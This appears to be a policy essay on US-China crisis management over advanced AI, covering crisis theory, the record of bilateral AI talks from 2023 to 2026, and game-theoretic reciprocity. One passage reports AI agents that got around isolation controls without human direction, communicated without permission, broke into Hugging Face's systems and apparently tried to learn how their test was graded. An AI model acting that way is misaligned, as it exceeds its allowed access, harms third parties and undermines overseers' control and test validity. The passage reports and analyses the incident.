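# Sustained relations between rival states and crisis management over advanced AI

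## Crises between rival states over advanced AI, and what lasting contact is said to do

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Some officials and scholars in both countries argue that the two governments should still keep up regular contact on AI. They expect this contact to make each side more restrained and more willing to return the other's restraint, so that the two would handle an AI emergency better. The argument draws on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow kept up talks and a direct line between their capitals while they aimed nuclear missiles at each other. It now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them.

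*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity" for managing shared risks and keeping the rivalry from producing "avoidable crises". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does not expect talks to end the competition. Judging the case for dialogue requires knowing what tends to go wrong in a crisis and how AI could cause one.

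### Crisis and crisis management

A crisis, as the word is used here, is a short period in which leaders see a high risk of armed conflict or comparable harm and have little time to decide. Scholars share no single definition, but most definitions include threat and time pressure. Stephen Cimbala and Adam Lowther, in a chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, also include confusion about what is happening in theirs. Crisis management means protecting one's interests in such a period while keeping it from escalating into a conflict neither side wants. These aims conflict because a government could always avoid war by giving in, at the expense of its interests.

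In *Presidential Control of Force*, the American political scientist Alexander George (1967) uses two cases to work out what crisis management requires, beginning with the Korean War. In September 1950 General Douglas MacArthur defeated the North Korean army at Inchon, and President Harry Truman's administration then widened its aim to unifying the peninsula. George finds no vital American interest in the new aim, which the administration adopted on the momentum of victory. Truman discounted Chinese warnings of intervention. In October he approved instructions that let MacArthur keep fighting Chinese troops as long as the general judged that he had a reasonable chance of success. By mid-November Truman's three chief advisers all thought MacArthur's forces were dangerously spread out, but none of them raised this with the president. A Chinese offensive at the end of the month drove the United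 Nations armies into a long retreat.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a contrasting case. When the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy limited his aim to getting them removed and did not also seek to overthrow Fidel Castro. His advisers compared an air strike with a naval blockade. The strike would have required a massive bombardment without any assurance of destroying every missile, and it might have killed enough Soviet personnel to push Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, into retaliating. The blockade did not directly affect the missiles already on the island, but Kennedy could begin it without firing a shot and tighten it gradually, and it gave Khrushchev time to think. Kennedy combined the blockade with a conditional pledge not to invade Cuba.

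From the Cuban deliberations George drew seven criteria for using force in a crisis. Together with the Korean lesson about war aims, they come down to one political requirement and three operational ones. The political requirement is to limit one's aims, since a rival who stands to lose something vital has little reason to back down. The operational requirements concern how a government carries out its policy:

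- Civilian leaders authorise each military step and can alter it as events unfold.
- The steps leave pauses in which the opponent can assess what has happened and reply.
- The signals are clear. Each step shows resolve, matches the stated demand and does not look like the opening of a large war.

George did not offer Cuba as a recipe. He thought the circumstances there unusually favourable, and expected severe limits on such fine control elsewhere.

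Cimbala and Lowther restate George's requirements for an age of cyber operations and add two that his list only implies. Each side should leave the other a face-saving way out, as Kennedy did when he privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from NATO countries, and each needs an accurate picture of the other's intentions and forces. Cimbala and Lowther fear that intrusions into warning and command systems will undermine all these requirements at once. A leader who no longer trusts these systems may prefer to strike before losing them altogether.

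Much of this list concerns how a government works internally. Truman's failure was largely in his dealings with his advisers and his general, and talks with Beijing would not have fixed it. Contact with a rival affects the signals between the two sides and how each sees the other. It may also give a government more time, because one that can ask a question and get a believable answer need not act on its worst guess. The Chinese warnings of 1950 are the part of the Korean case where a sender Washington knew better might have made a difference.

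### Four ways AI could start or worsen a crisis

Xiao lists erroneous warnings, misclassifications and unintended cyber actions as accidents that a distrustful government could mistake for hostility when it has little time to investigate. Cyber incidents are especially easy to misread because their source can stay unclear, whereas a state that fires a missile will almost certainly be identified.

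An event in July 2026 showed that accidents of this sort can begin without anyone intending them. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards when, without human direction, they got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

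Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the behaviour of the agents, each a running copy of a model that acts on its own to complete a task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test. The figures are estimates because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, often unreliable ones, to read the transcripts.

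For relations between states, the dates matter more than the numbers. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI took at least nine days to connect the intrusion with its own agents, which it did on 20 July and announced the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of such behaviour.

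The breach shows that models can reach outside systems without being asked to, but because both companies have their headquarters in the United States, it doesn't show that governments would mistake such an event for an attack. Such breaches can also cross borders. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

A crisis could begin with a deliberate attack that uses AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that people across industry and government regarded Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders.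 She distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents in research. Outsiders have more trouble telling the two apart, because an attacker may lie about what happened, and a claim of accident has been more believable since July 2026.

**Misuse by a third party.** Criminals or terrorists could use a capable model to attack one state and leave traces that point to the other. Xiao considers this the most promising subject for early cooperation, since neither government gains from a quarrel that someone else started. Cimbala and Lowther, however, write that Russia and China reportedly use unofficial hackers for operations they don't want officially linked to them. A government's denial of involvement in an attack may therefore be hard to believe even when it is true.

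A state's fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead can cause a crisis without any incident. Many American developers expect that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model able to perform any intellectual task a human can, will have a system that improves itself and leaves competitors behind. Leaders who believe this have a reason to act before the rival gets there. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers in Washington see a "winner-takes-all race". His colleague Scott Kennedy says that China sees several races and concentrates on using AI across its economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some Americans cannot believe this and wonder whether China has a hidden AGI programme.

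This last danger fits George's requirements worst of the four. To remove the fear, a state would have to demand that its rival stop or stay behind, which is hardly a limited aim. Contact could also backfire here, because a frank briefing on a new model might confirm what the other side feared.

### Who talks, and about what

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and only Track 1 talks can commit a government. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together, and Track 2 talks involve private experts only. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in AI, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments hold the power to decide in an emergency. Xiao also reports that Track 2 meetings already cover many of the technical questions, and sees the main obstacles to official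 progress as political.

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as advance notice of a missile test, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Xiao would start with designated emergency contact points for AI in the relevant agencies. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to establish, for warning each other of dangerous events involving AI, is also a confidence-building measure. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, counts dialogue itself as one. Xiao's suggestion of voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities goes further, because a government that kept to such a list would be limiting its own activities.

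### The argument in four premises

The claim concerns a sustained relation: regular official contact between the same institutions, with an agenda carried from one meeting to the next, that continues through disputes and changes of government. Restraint means not using an option that a state has and would otherwise gain from using. Reciprocity means answering the other side's conduct in kind. With these terms the argument runs as follows:

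1. Repeated contact makes each side's conduct easier for the other to read.
2. Conduct that is easier to read makes reciprocity and restraint more likely.
3. Reciprocity and restraint improve what both sides do in a crisis.
4. All of this holds for AI, although private firms build it and it changes fast.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Contact could still be useful if the middle premises were false. A call to correct a false belief about an accident works only if the caller is believed, but it may not require the states to have shown each other restraint before.

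The premise that lasting contact helps rivals read each other assumes that officials who deal with the same counterparts for years learn what is normal for them and notice departures from it. Evidence against it would include rivals who met regularly but still misjudged each other as badly as strangers do, or who used their meetings to mislead. The official US-Chinese talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 are a small example of how hard a rival can be to read. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese lack of interest was largely real, but Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts it. Because this was only one meeting, it cannot test whether repeated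 contact helps.

A rival whose conduct is easy to read may still be hostile, and understanding it better then gives no reason for restraint. Sullivan says that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Rivals can also reciprocate harmful measures. Xiao describes several from 2026. American officials floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba barred its staff from using it. The second premise would fail if governments in steady contact kept adding such measures at the same rate, or if one side's concessions regularly went unanswered. An accord of November 2024, six months after Geneva, on keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons is evidence for the premise.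 However, it counts as restraint only if one of the two states would otherwise have gained from putting AI there.

The claim that mutual restraint improves conduct in a crisis would be weakened if crises escalated between states with a long record of such restraint. Crises that ended well between states without that record would show that it is not necessary. The Cuban missile crisis is slight evidence that it is not, since in George's account the choice of the blockade came from repeated argument among Kennedy's own advisers. Leaders may also want other things more than a settlement. *Crisis management in the nuclear age*, a 1987 report on the superpowers, stresses that resolving a crisis sometimes competes with their other goals.

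The chain could fail for AI even if it held for missiles and warships, which governments own and can count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without such reports, an official with an open line to Beijing may have no information to send. The pace of development is a separate difficulty. More than two years passed after Geneva without another official dialogue on AI, and Mythos appeared during that time.

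An incident would therefore count against the fourth premise if governments learned of it from a company's public statement, too late to warn anyone. So would a series of talks whose agenda kept going out of date between meetings as new models appeared. An incident would count in favour if the company reported it to its own government within hours, and that government told the rival before the rival had drawn its own conclusions.

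## What makes a relation sustained, and whether US and Chinese talks on AI qualify

The four-premise argument is about sustained relations, so the record of US-Chinese contact on AI can support or weaken it only if that contact is sustained. In an episodic dialogue, by contrast, governments call separate meetings for particular occasions, with no standing staff, schedule or duty to follow up. A single meeting looks much the same in both cases, but what officials do before and after it differs.

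### Five tests

The definition of a sustained relation already contains four tests, and working staff add a fifth. A relation is sustained to the extent that it passes them:

1. The meetings follow a schedule. Officials know roughly when they will next meet, and the date does not depend on a summit.
2. The same institutions take part on each side. People change jobs, but a ministry keeps its files and can train a successor.
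3. The agenda carries forward, so that each meeting begins with what the last one left unfinished.
4. Each side has working staff with a mandate. Particular offices have orders to prepare the meetings, answer questions between them and follow up.
5. The relation survives a serious dispute or a change of government.

Two governments could meet the first four conditions within about a year of starting to talk. They cannot show that their relation survives trouble until something has gone wrong, so nobody can be sure during the first calm months that it is sustained.

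Good results are not on the list, because a definition that admitted only successful relations would make the argument true by wording alone.

The US and Chinese militaries' talks about encounters at sea and in the air, held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, come close to qualifying as a sustained relation. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. Both times it reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for such encounters, and in Shanghai it also agreed on topics for 2027. Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports the same, but both accounts rest on a statement by the Chinese navy. The talks' weak point is survival, since China stopped them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then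 Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. They did then outlast the change of US administration in January 2025.

### Hotlines, détente, friendship and fruitless meetings

People often mistake four other things for a sustained relation. One is a hotline, a device whose value in an emergency depends on who is at each end and what authority they hold. Governments can install a hotline and then neglect it.

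A sustained relation between rivals can outlast détente, a general easing of tension like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The two countries set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle disputes over their arms treaties, and it kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended détente.

Friendship between leaders can quickly restart a stalled negotiation, but it lasts only until one of them leaves office or changes his mind.

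Regular meetings that achieve little, such as the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue, are harder to classify because they can pass nearly every test. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao created the dialogue in April 2009, and it met once a year, alternately in Washington and Beijing, until June 2016. The secretary of state and the treasury secretary led the American side, and a state councillor and a vice-premier led the Chinese side. Working groups on subjects such as climate change met between the annual rounds. The May 2012 round went ahead even though Chen Guangcheng, a Chinese activist, had just taken refuge in the American embassy in Beijing. The meetings also continued after Xi Jinping succeeded Hu, and after China suspended the dialogue's working group on cyber issues in 2014.

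The later rounds ended with lists of more than a hundred outcomes, many of them promises to keep talking or descriptions of projects already under way. The climate working group kept the two countries' negotiators in touch before their presidents jointly announced emission targets in November 2014. But China began building outposts on reefs in the South China Sea in late 2013, and three further rounds of talks did not stop it.

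The dialogue was a sustained relation while it lasted, whatever its results. It therefore counts against the strong version of the claim, that regular contact is enough to produce restraint. It counts less against the weaker version, that contact makes restraint more likely, because nobody knows what China would have built without the meetings. Eight years of schedules, staff and agendas also did not protect the dialogue from a change of American president. A few months after Donald Trump took office in 2017, he and Xi replaced it with four new dialogues, and the economic one met only once.

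### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

Official contact on AI began in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

The delegations help to explain why. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese delegation included people from the foreign ministry,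 the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The American and Chinese delegations to the meeting were mismatched mainly in who led them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led for China, with support from the agencies that usually deal with technical AI questions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduute urgent AI risks* describes the mismatch as American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, which is slightly too simple because the Chinese ministries for science and industry and the internet regulator also sent people. Beijing seemed to treat AI as one part of stabilising the overall relationship, much as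 it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated the meeting as a specialised channel for AI risk, misuse and security.

Such a mismatch matters most after the meeting. If an American official had a question about how a Chinese model behaved, the obvious person to call would have been a diplomat responsible for a region of the world. A Chinese diplomat hoping to trade progress on AI safety for relief from chip export controls would have faced an American team with a narrower brief. Both sides called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue, but they issued no joint statement and began no joint project.

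The only written result of the Biden years came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi, at their last meeting, in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether or not this counts as restraint, the way they reached it bears on the tests. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, and that agreement was far from certain because talks with Washington on AI and nuclear weapons would open a gap between China and Russia. If so, the negotiation began before Geneva and continued for six months after it, which would be the closest the two governments came in those years to carrying an agenda forward. It would also mean that the public list of meetings understates the amount of contact, since officials do not announce every exchange of drafts.

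### The gap, and the agreement in Beijing

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's envoy post survived the change of American government in January 2025, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Chhabra, for example, was a special assistant to the president, and an incoming president normally chooses his own. The foreign ministry department that had led China's side lost its counterpart. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration was lukewarm about restarting the talks and focused on chips and computing power.

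Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch talks on AI between their governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but then said it was hard to adopt any while the two countries were competing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, sounded more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practice to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

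The Chinese government had announced a dialogue, the American president was undecided about its purpose, and neither side had given a date. AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* summarises Chinese specialists' ideas for the agenda. One specialist thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and suggested starting with technical exchanges on evaluating models, scenario exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

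### New York and Washington, September 2026

The gap between talks on AI ended on Sunday 20 September 2026, two years and four months after Geneva, during a round of trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reprints an account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Despite the headline, the account mentions AI in only one short sentence at the end.

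The American account emphasized AI more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents. Beforehand, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* had described the coming talks as the first on AI under Trump. Paul Triolo expected them to settle little beyond basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

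Xi then came to Washington for a two-day summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published on 25 September, observed that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that included such an agreement.

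Apart from the name of the technology, the US and Chinese governments described the result in almost the same words, which suggests that officials had agreed on a text. The White House, quoted by Berkowitz, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

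The American and Chinese accounts differ in two small ways. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese account uses "AI". The White House also expected the next meeting "by November", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the same, while the Chinese side placed it in November. Both called it the next exchange, so they presumably counted New York as the first.

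Neither government has explained publicly which events would justify using the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were how the text defines an incident and who sits at each end. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, call the deal only an "apparent" agreement. Beijing was more positive about the prospects. Three days after the summit, The Express Tribune reported its official position under the headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

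### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he mentioned the incident channel again. The Chinese specialist's list after the May summit had included both model evaluation and incident communication. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it had still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

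Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, in Shenzhen or elsewhere, that month. Officials may have held one quietly. If they did not, the leaders' meeting took its place, and any discussion of AI had to share the hour with other subjects. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump's opening remarks dealt with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the trade balance and American farmers. The channel's status is just as unclear. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, and neither government seems to have said since that it is open.

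The most substantial result came to light the next day, on American television. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
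- The technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These are different commitments. A drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish would break the first but might be consistent with the other two. Under the third, a human could approve an operation at the outset and leave every later decision to machines. A written text would show which version the leaders meant, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. The nearest Chinese wording is vaguer and covers AI in general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control". Xinhua thus reports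 a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent reports an agreement between the two leaders about armed forces.

Trump also said at a White House press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply to the two countries.

The next occasion is the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and saw the event as a setting for the two leaders to meet. At the start of December, Xi's attendance was uncertain. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian news report, says Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and that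 they would meet. According to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*, a Greek report of his remarks on 4 December, he said only that China would be represented in some way. Reports of the plans mention no session on AI.

### The record against the five tests

The table compares the AI talks with the two other US-Chinese arrangements described above.

| Test | Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2009–2016 | Military maritime talks | AI talks, 2023–2026 |
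|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Yes, yearly | Yes, yearly, with working groups | No, dates follow summits |
| Same institutions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agenda carried forward | Yes, though often as repetition | Yes | Partly, since September 2026 |
| Working staff with a mandate | Yes | Yes | None that either side has named |
| Survival | Outlasted disputes and a Chinese handover, but not the American one of 2017 | Stopped from 2022 to 2024, then outlasted the American handover of 2025 | Did not outlast the American handover of 2025 |

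The AI talks fail most clearly on institutions, because the lead bodies changed on both sides. The NSC and the State Department led for the United States in Geneva, but the Treasury led in 2026. A regional department of the foreign ministry led for China in Geneva, and a vice-premier responsible for the economy led its delegation in New York. A Chinese diplomat who learned in 2024 how Chhabra's office worked would have had little use for that knowledge in 2026.

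The United States and China do not yet have a sustained relation on AI, even if the dialogue of September 2026 is counted separately from the failed attempt at Geneva. Counting them separately is reasonable, and the relation then does better on institutions and agenda, because Bessent has led for the United States throughout the second period and the incident channel remained on the agenda from September to November. But by the end of November this relation was only about ten weeks old, which is too short to have passed the survival test, and it had no published schedule or staff. It did come through a small dispute, since the leaders met three days after Washington tightened its rules on chips.

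The ratio of summits to working meetings also suggests that the talks on AI are not a working institution, in which one would expect many more meetings of officials than of presidents. AI came up at five meetings of the two presidents, in Woodside, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In the same three years, the two governments are publicly known to have held one official meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva, and one where it was an additional item, in New York. By comparison, the maritime working group met twice in 2026 alone.

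Finding the staff may be difficult even with good will. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, the main federal body for testing AI belongs to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury runs the dialogue. Lee and Hedlin put the testing body's yearly budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British equivalent. They also note that China has no specialised central agency for AI safety and divides oversight among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Even a capable Treasury team might therefore not know which Chinese office to contact.

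### Leaders' rapport and institutional ties

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Xi replied that Trump's efforts would go down in history and that he remained committed to working with him. Xi had also met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

Trump promised good relations for as long as he and Xi hold office, and did not mention their successors. That remark is weak evidence, because he may only have been flattering Xi, as leaders do at summits. His position on guardrails is better evidence. In May he thought them hard to combine with competition, in September he was still reluctant to add any, and in November he announced that he and Xi would make some together. The change may be good, but Trump made it himself after meetings with Xi, and he could reverse it the same way.

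A personal tie can, however, produce an institution. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade as well as to talk about AI. News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board began operating in late September and that its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The full board had already held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Six months after the summit, the AI dialogue still had no named office, and no one had announced a separate meeting for it.

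The subject probably explains part of the difference. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and export controls, and that governments may start with easy subjects to build trust. Officials also have experience running trade committees, but none running an AI incident channel between rivals. Still, the comparison shows that Washington and Beijing could set up a new body within six months, so a general inability to do so doesn't explain the slow start of the AI dialogue.

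Chinese official accounts suggest that ties between the two countries' institutions are closely connected to ties between their leaders. The readouts of the New York talks, the farm talks and the maritime talks in Shanghai all describe the work as carrying out the consensus of the two heads of state. Geopolitechs finds similar language in the Chinese account of the 2024 Geneva talks, when Biden was president, so the formula did not depend on a friendship with Trump. But it does imply that Chinese officials want their leader's visible approval before they deal with Americans. If so, a quarrel between the presidents could halt the institutions' work as well as make summits less friendly. Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams should keep pace, and Global Times reports that the governments will draw up an action plan for the relationship. A plan that named the offices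 responsible for AI, and set dates for them to meet when no summit was near, would do more to sustain the relation than another cordial meeting between the presidents.

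## Reciprocity: when repeated dealings make cooperation worth keeping

The argument's second premise is that governments that can interpret each other's conduct are more likely to return each other's restraint. Whether doing so benefits them depends on what they would gain by cheating, what they would lose later as a result, and how likely they are to still be dealing with each other by then. A simple repeated game quantifies these factors and helps identify which ones regular official contact could change.

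### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, starts from the absence of a world government to enforce states' promises. Without one, cooperation between states has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity meets this condition because each state can enforce a bargain by withholding its own part.

Keohane distinguishes two forms of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is a prompt, conditional exchange of particular acts of equal value, as when two governments cut tariffs on each other's goods on the same day. Diffuse reciprocity means giving without an exact or immediate return, in the expectation that exchanges will balance over time, as when allies share intelligence for decades without counting the reports.

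Specific reciprocity protects a state from exploitation, but the two sides must agree on what counts as equal, which is hard in AI. If an American company discovers a dangerous flaw in its model and Washington warns Beijing, China may have no comparable flaw to report that month, and nobody knows how many advanced chips the warning is worth. Under diffuse reciprocity, Washington could wait for Beijing to return the favor. But as *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out, the party that gives first risks exploitation and must therefore trust the other.

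Rivals usually lack that trust, so they are likely to begin with specific exchanges. A sustained relation could help them move beyond such exchanges, because its institutions keep a record of what each side has given. In an episodic dialogue, the two sides have to balance what they give and receive before the meeting ends, because they don't know when they will meet again.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

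Suppose the United States and China agree to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to delay any model that fails. Each can keep the deal or secretly break it. The table gives invented payoffs for one year, with the American payoff first.

| | China keeps the deal | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The US keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The US breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

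Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. If one side cheats while the other keeps its word, the cheater gets T (temptation, here 5) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff, 0). If both keep their word, each gets R (reward, 3). If both cheat, the result is an open race and each gets P (punishment, 1). A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. If the two governments play only once, each does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

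Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) describes computer tournaments in which strategies for a repeated game competed with one another. The most robust strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move (Axelrod, 2000). It works only if the players expect to meet again and care about what happens then. Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for the weight that players give to expected later dealings when they decide what to do now.

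How long the shadow must be follows from a short calculation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. Suppose each side threatens that after any breach it will never cooperate again, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. A side that always keeps the deal receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that breaks it receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

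R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government may value next year less than this year both because it is impatient and because the relation may have ended by then. Suppose impatience alone gives next year a weight of 0.95, and the relation ends in any year with probability q. Then δ = 0.95 × (1 − q), and cooperation survives as long as q is below about 47 percent.

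That is a generous margin, but it depends on both sides disliking the open race. If one side thinks a race would do it little harm, perhaps because it expects to win, its P might be 2.5. The required δ then rises to 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the highest tolerable risk falls to about 16 percent a year.

Faster detection can restore most of the lost margin. If each side discovers and answers breaches within a quarter, δ has to reach 0.8 per quarter, which is equivalent to only 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 per year.

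| Payoff from an open race (P) | How often each side finds and answers breaches | Required δ | Highest tolerable risk, per year, that the relation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly | 0.5 a year | 47% |
| 2.5 | Yearly | 0.8 a year | 16% |
| 2.5 | Quarterly | 0.8 a quarter (0.41 a year) | 57% |

These limits assume the harshest possible threat. A tit-for-tat player punishes a breach only once if the rival then returns to the deal, so a rival that breaches once gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 a year later. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 2/3, which lowers the first limit in the table from 47 to about 30 percent. The other two limits don't change, because those cases already require a δ of at least 0.8.

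Two recent cases give a rough idea of the actual risk, though they are far too few to estimate a rate from. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue lasted eight years before a new American president ended it. One ending in eight years is about 12 percent a year, within even the tightest limit in the table. The Geneva channel on AI lasted less than a year, which puts it outside the limits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the present relationship.

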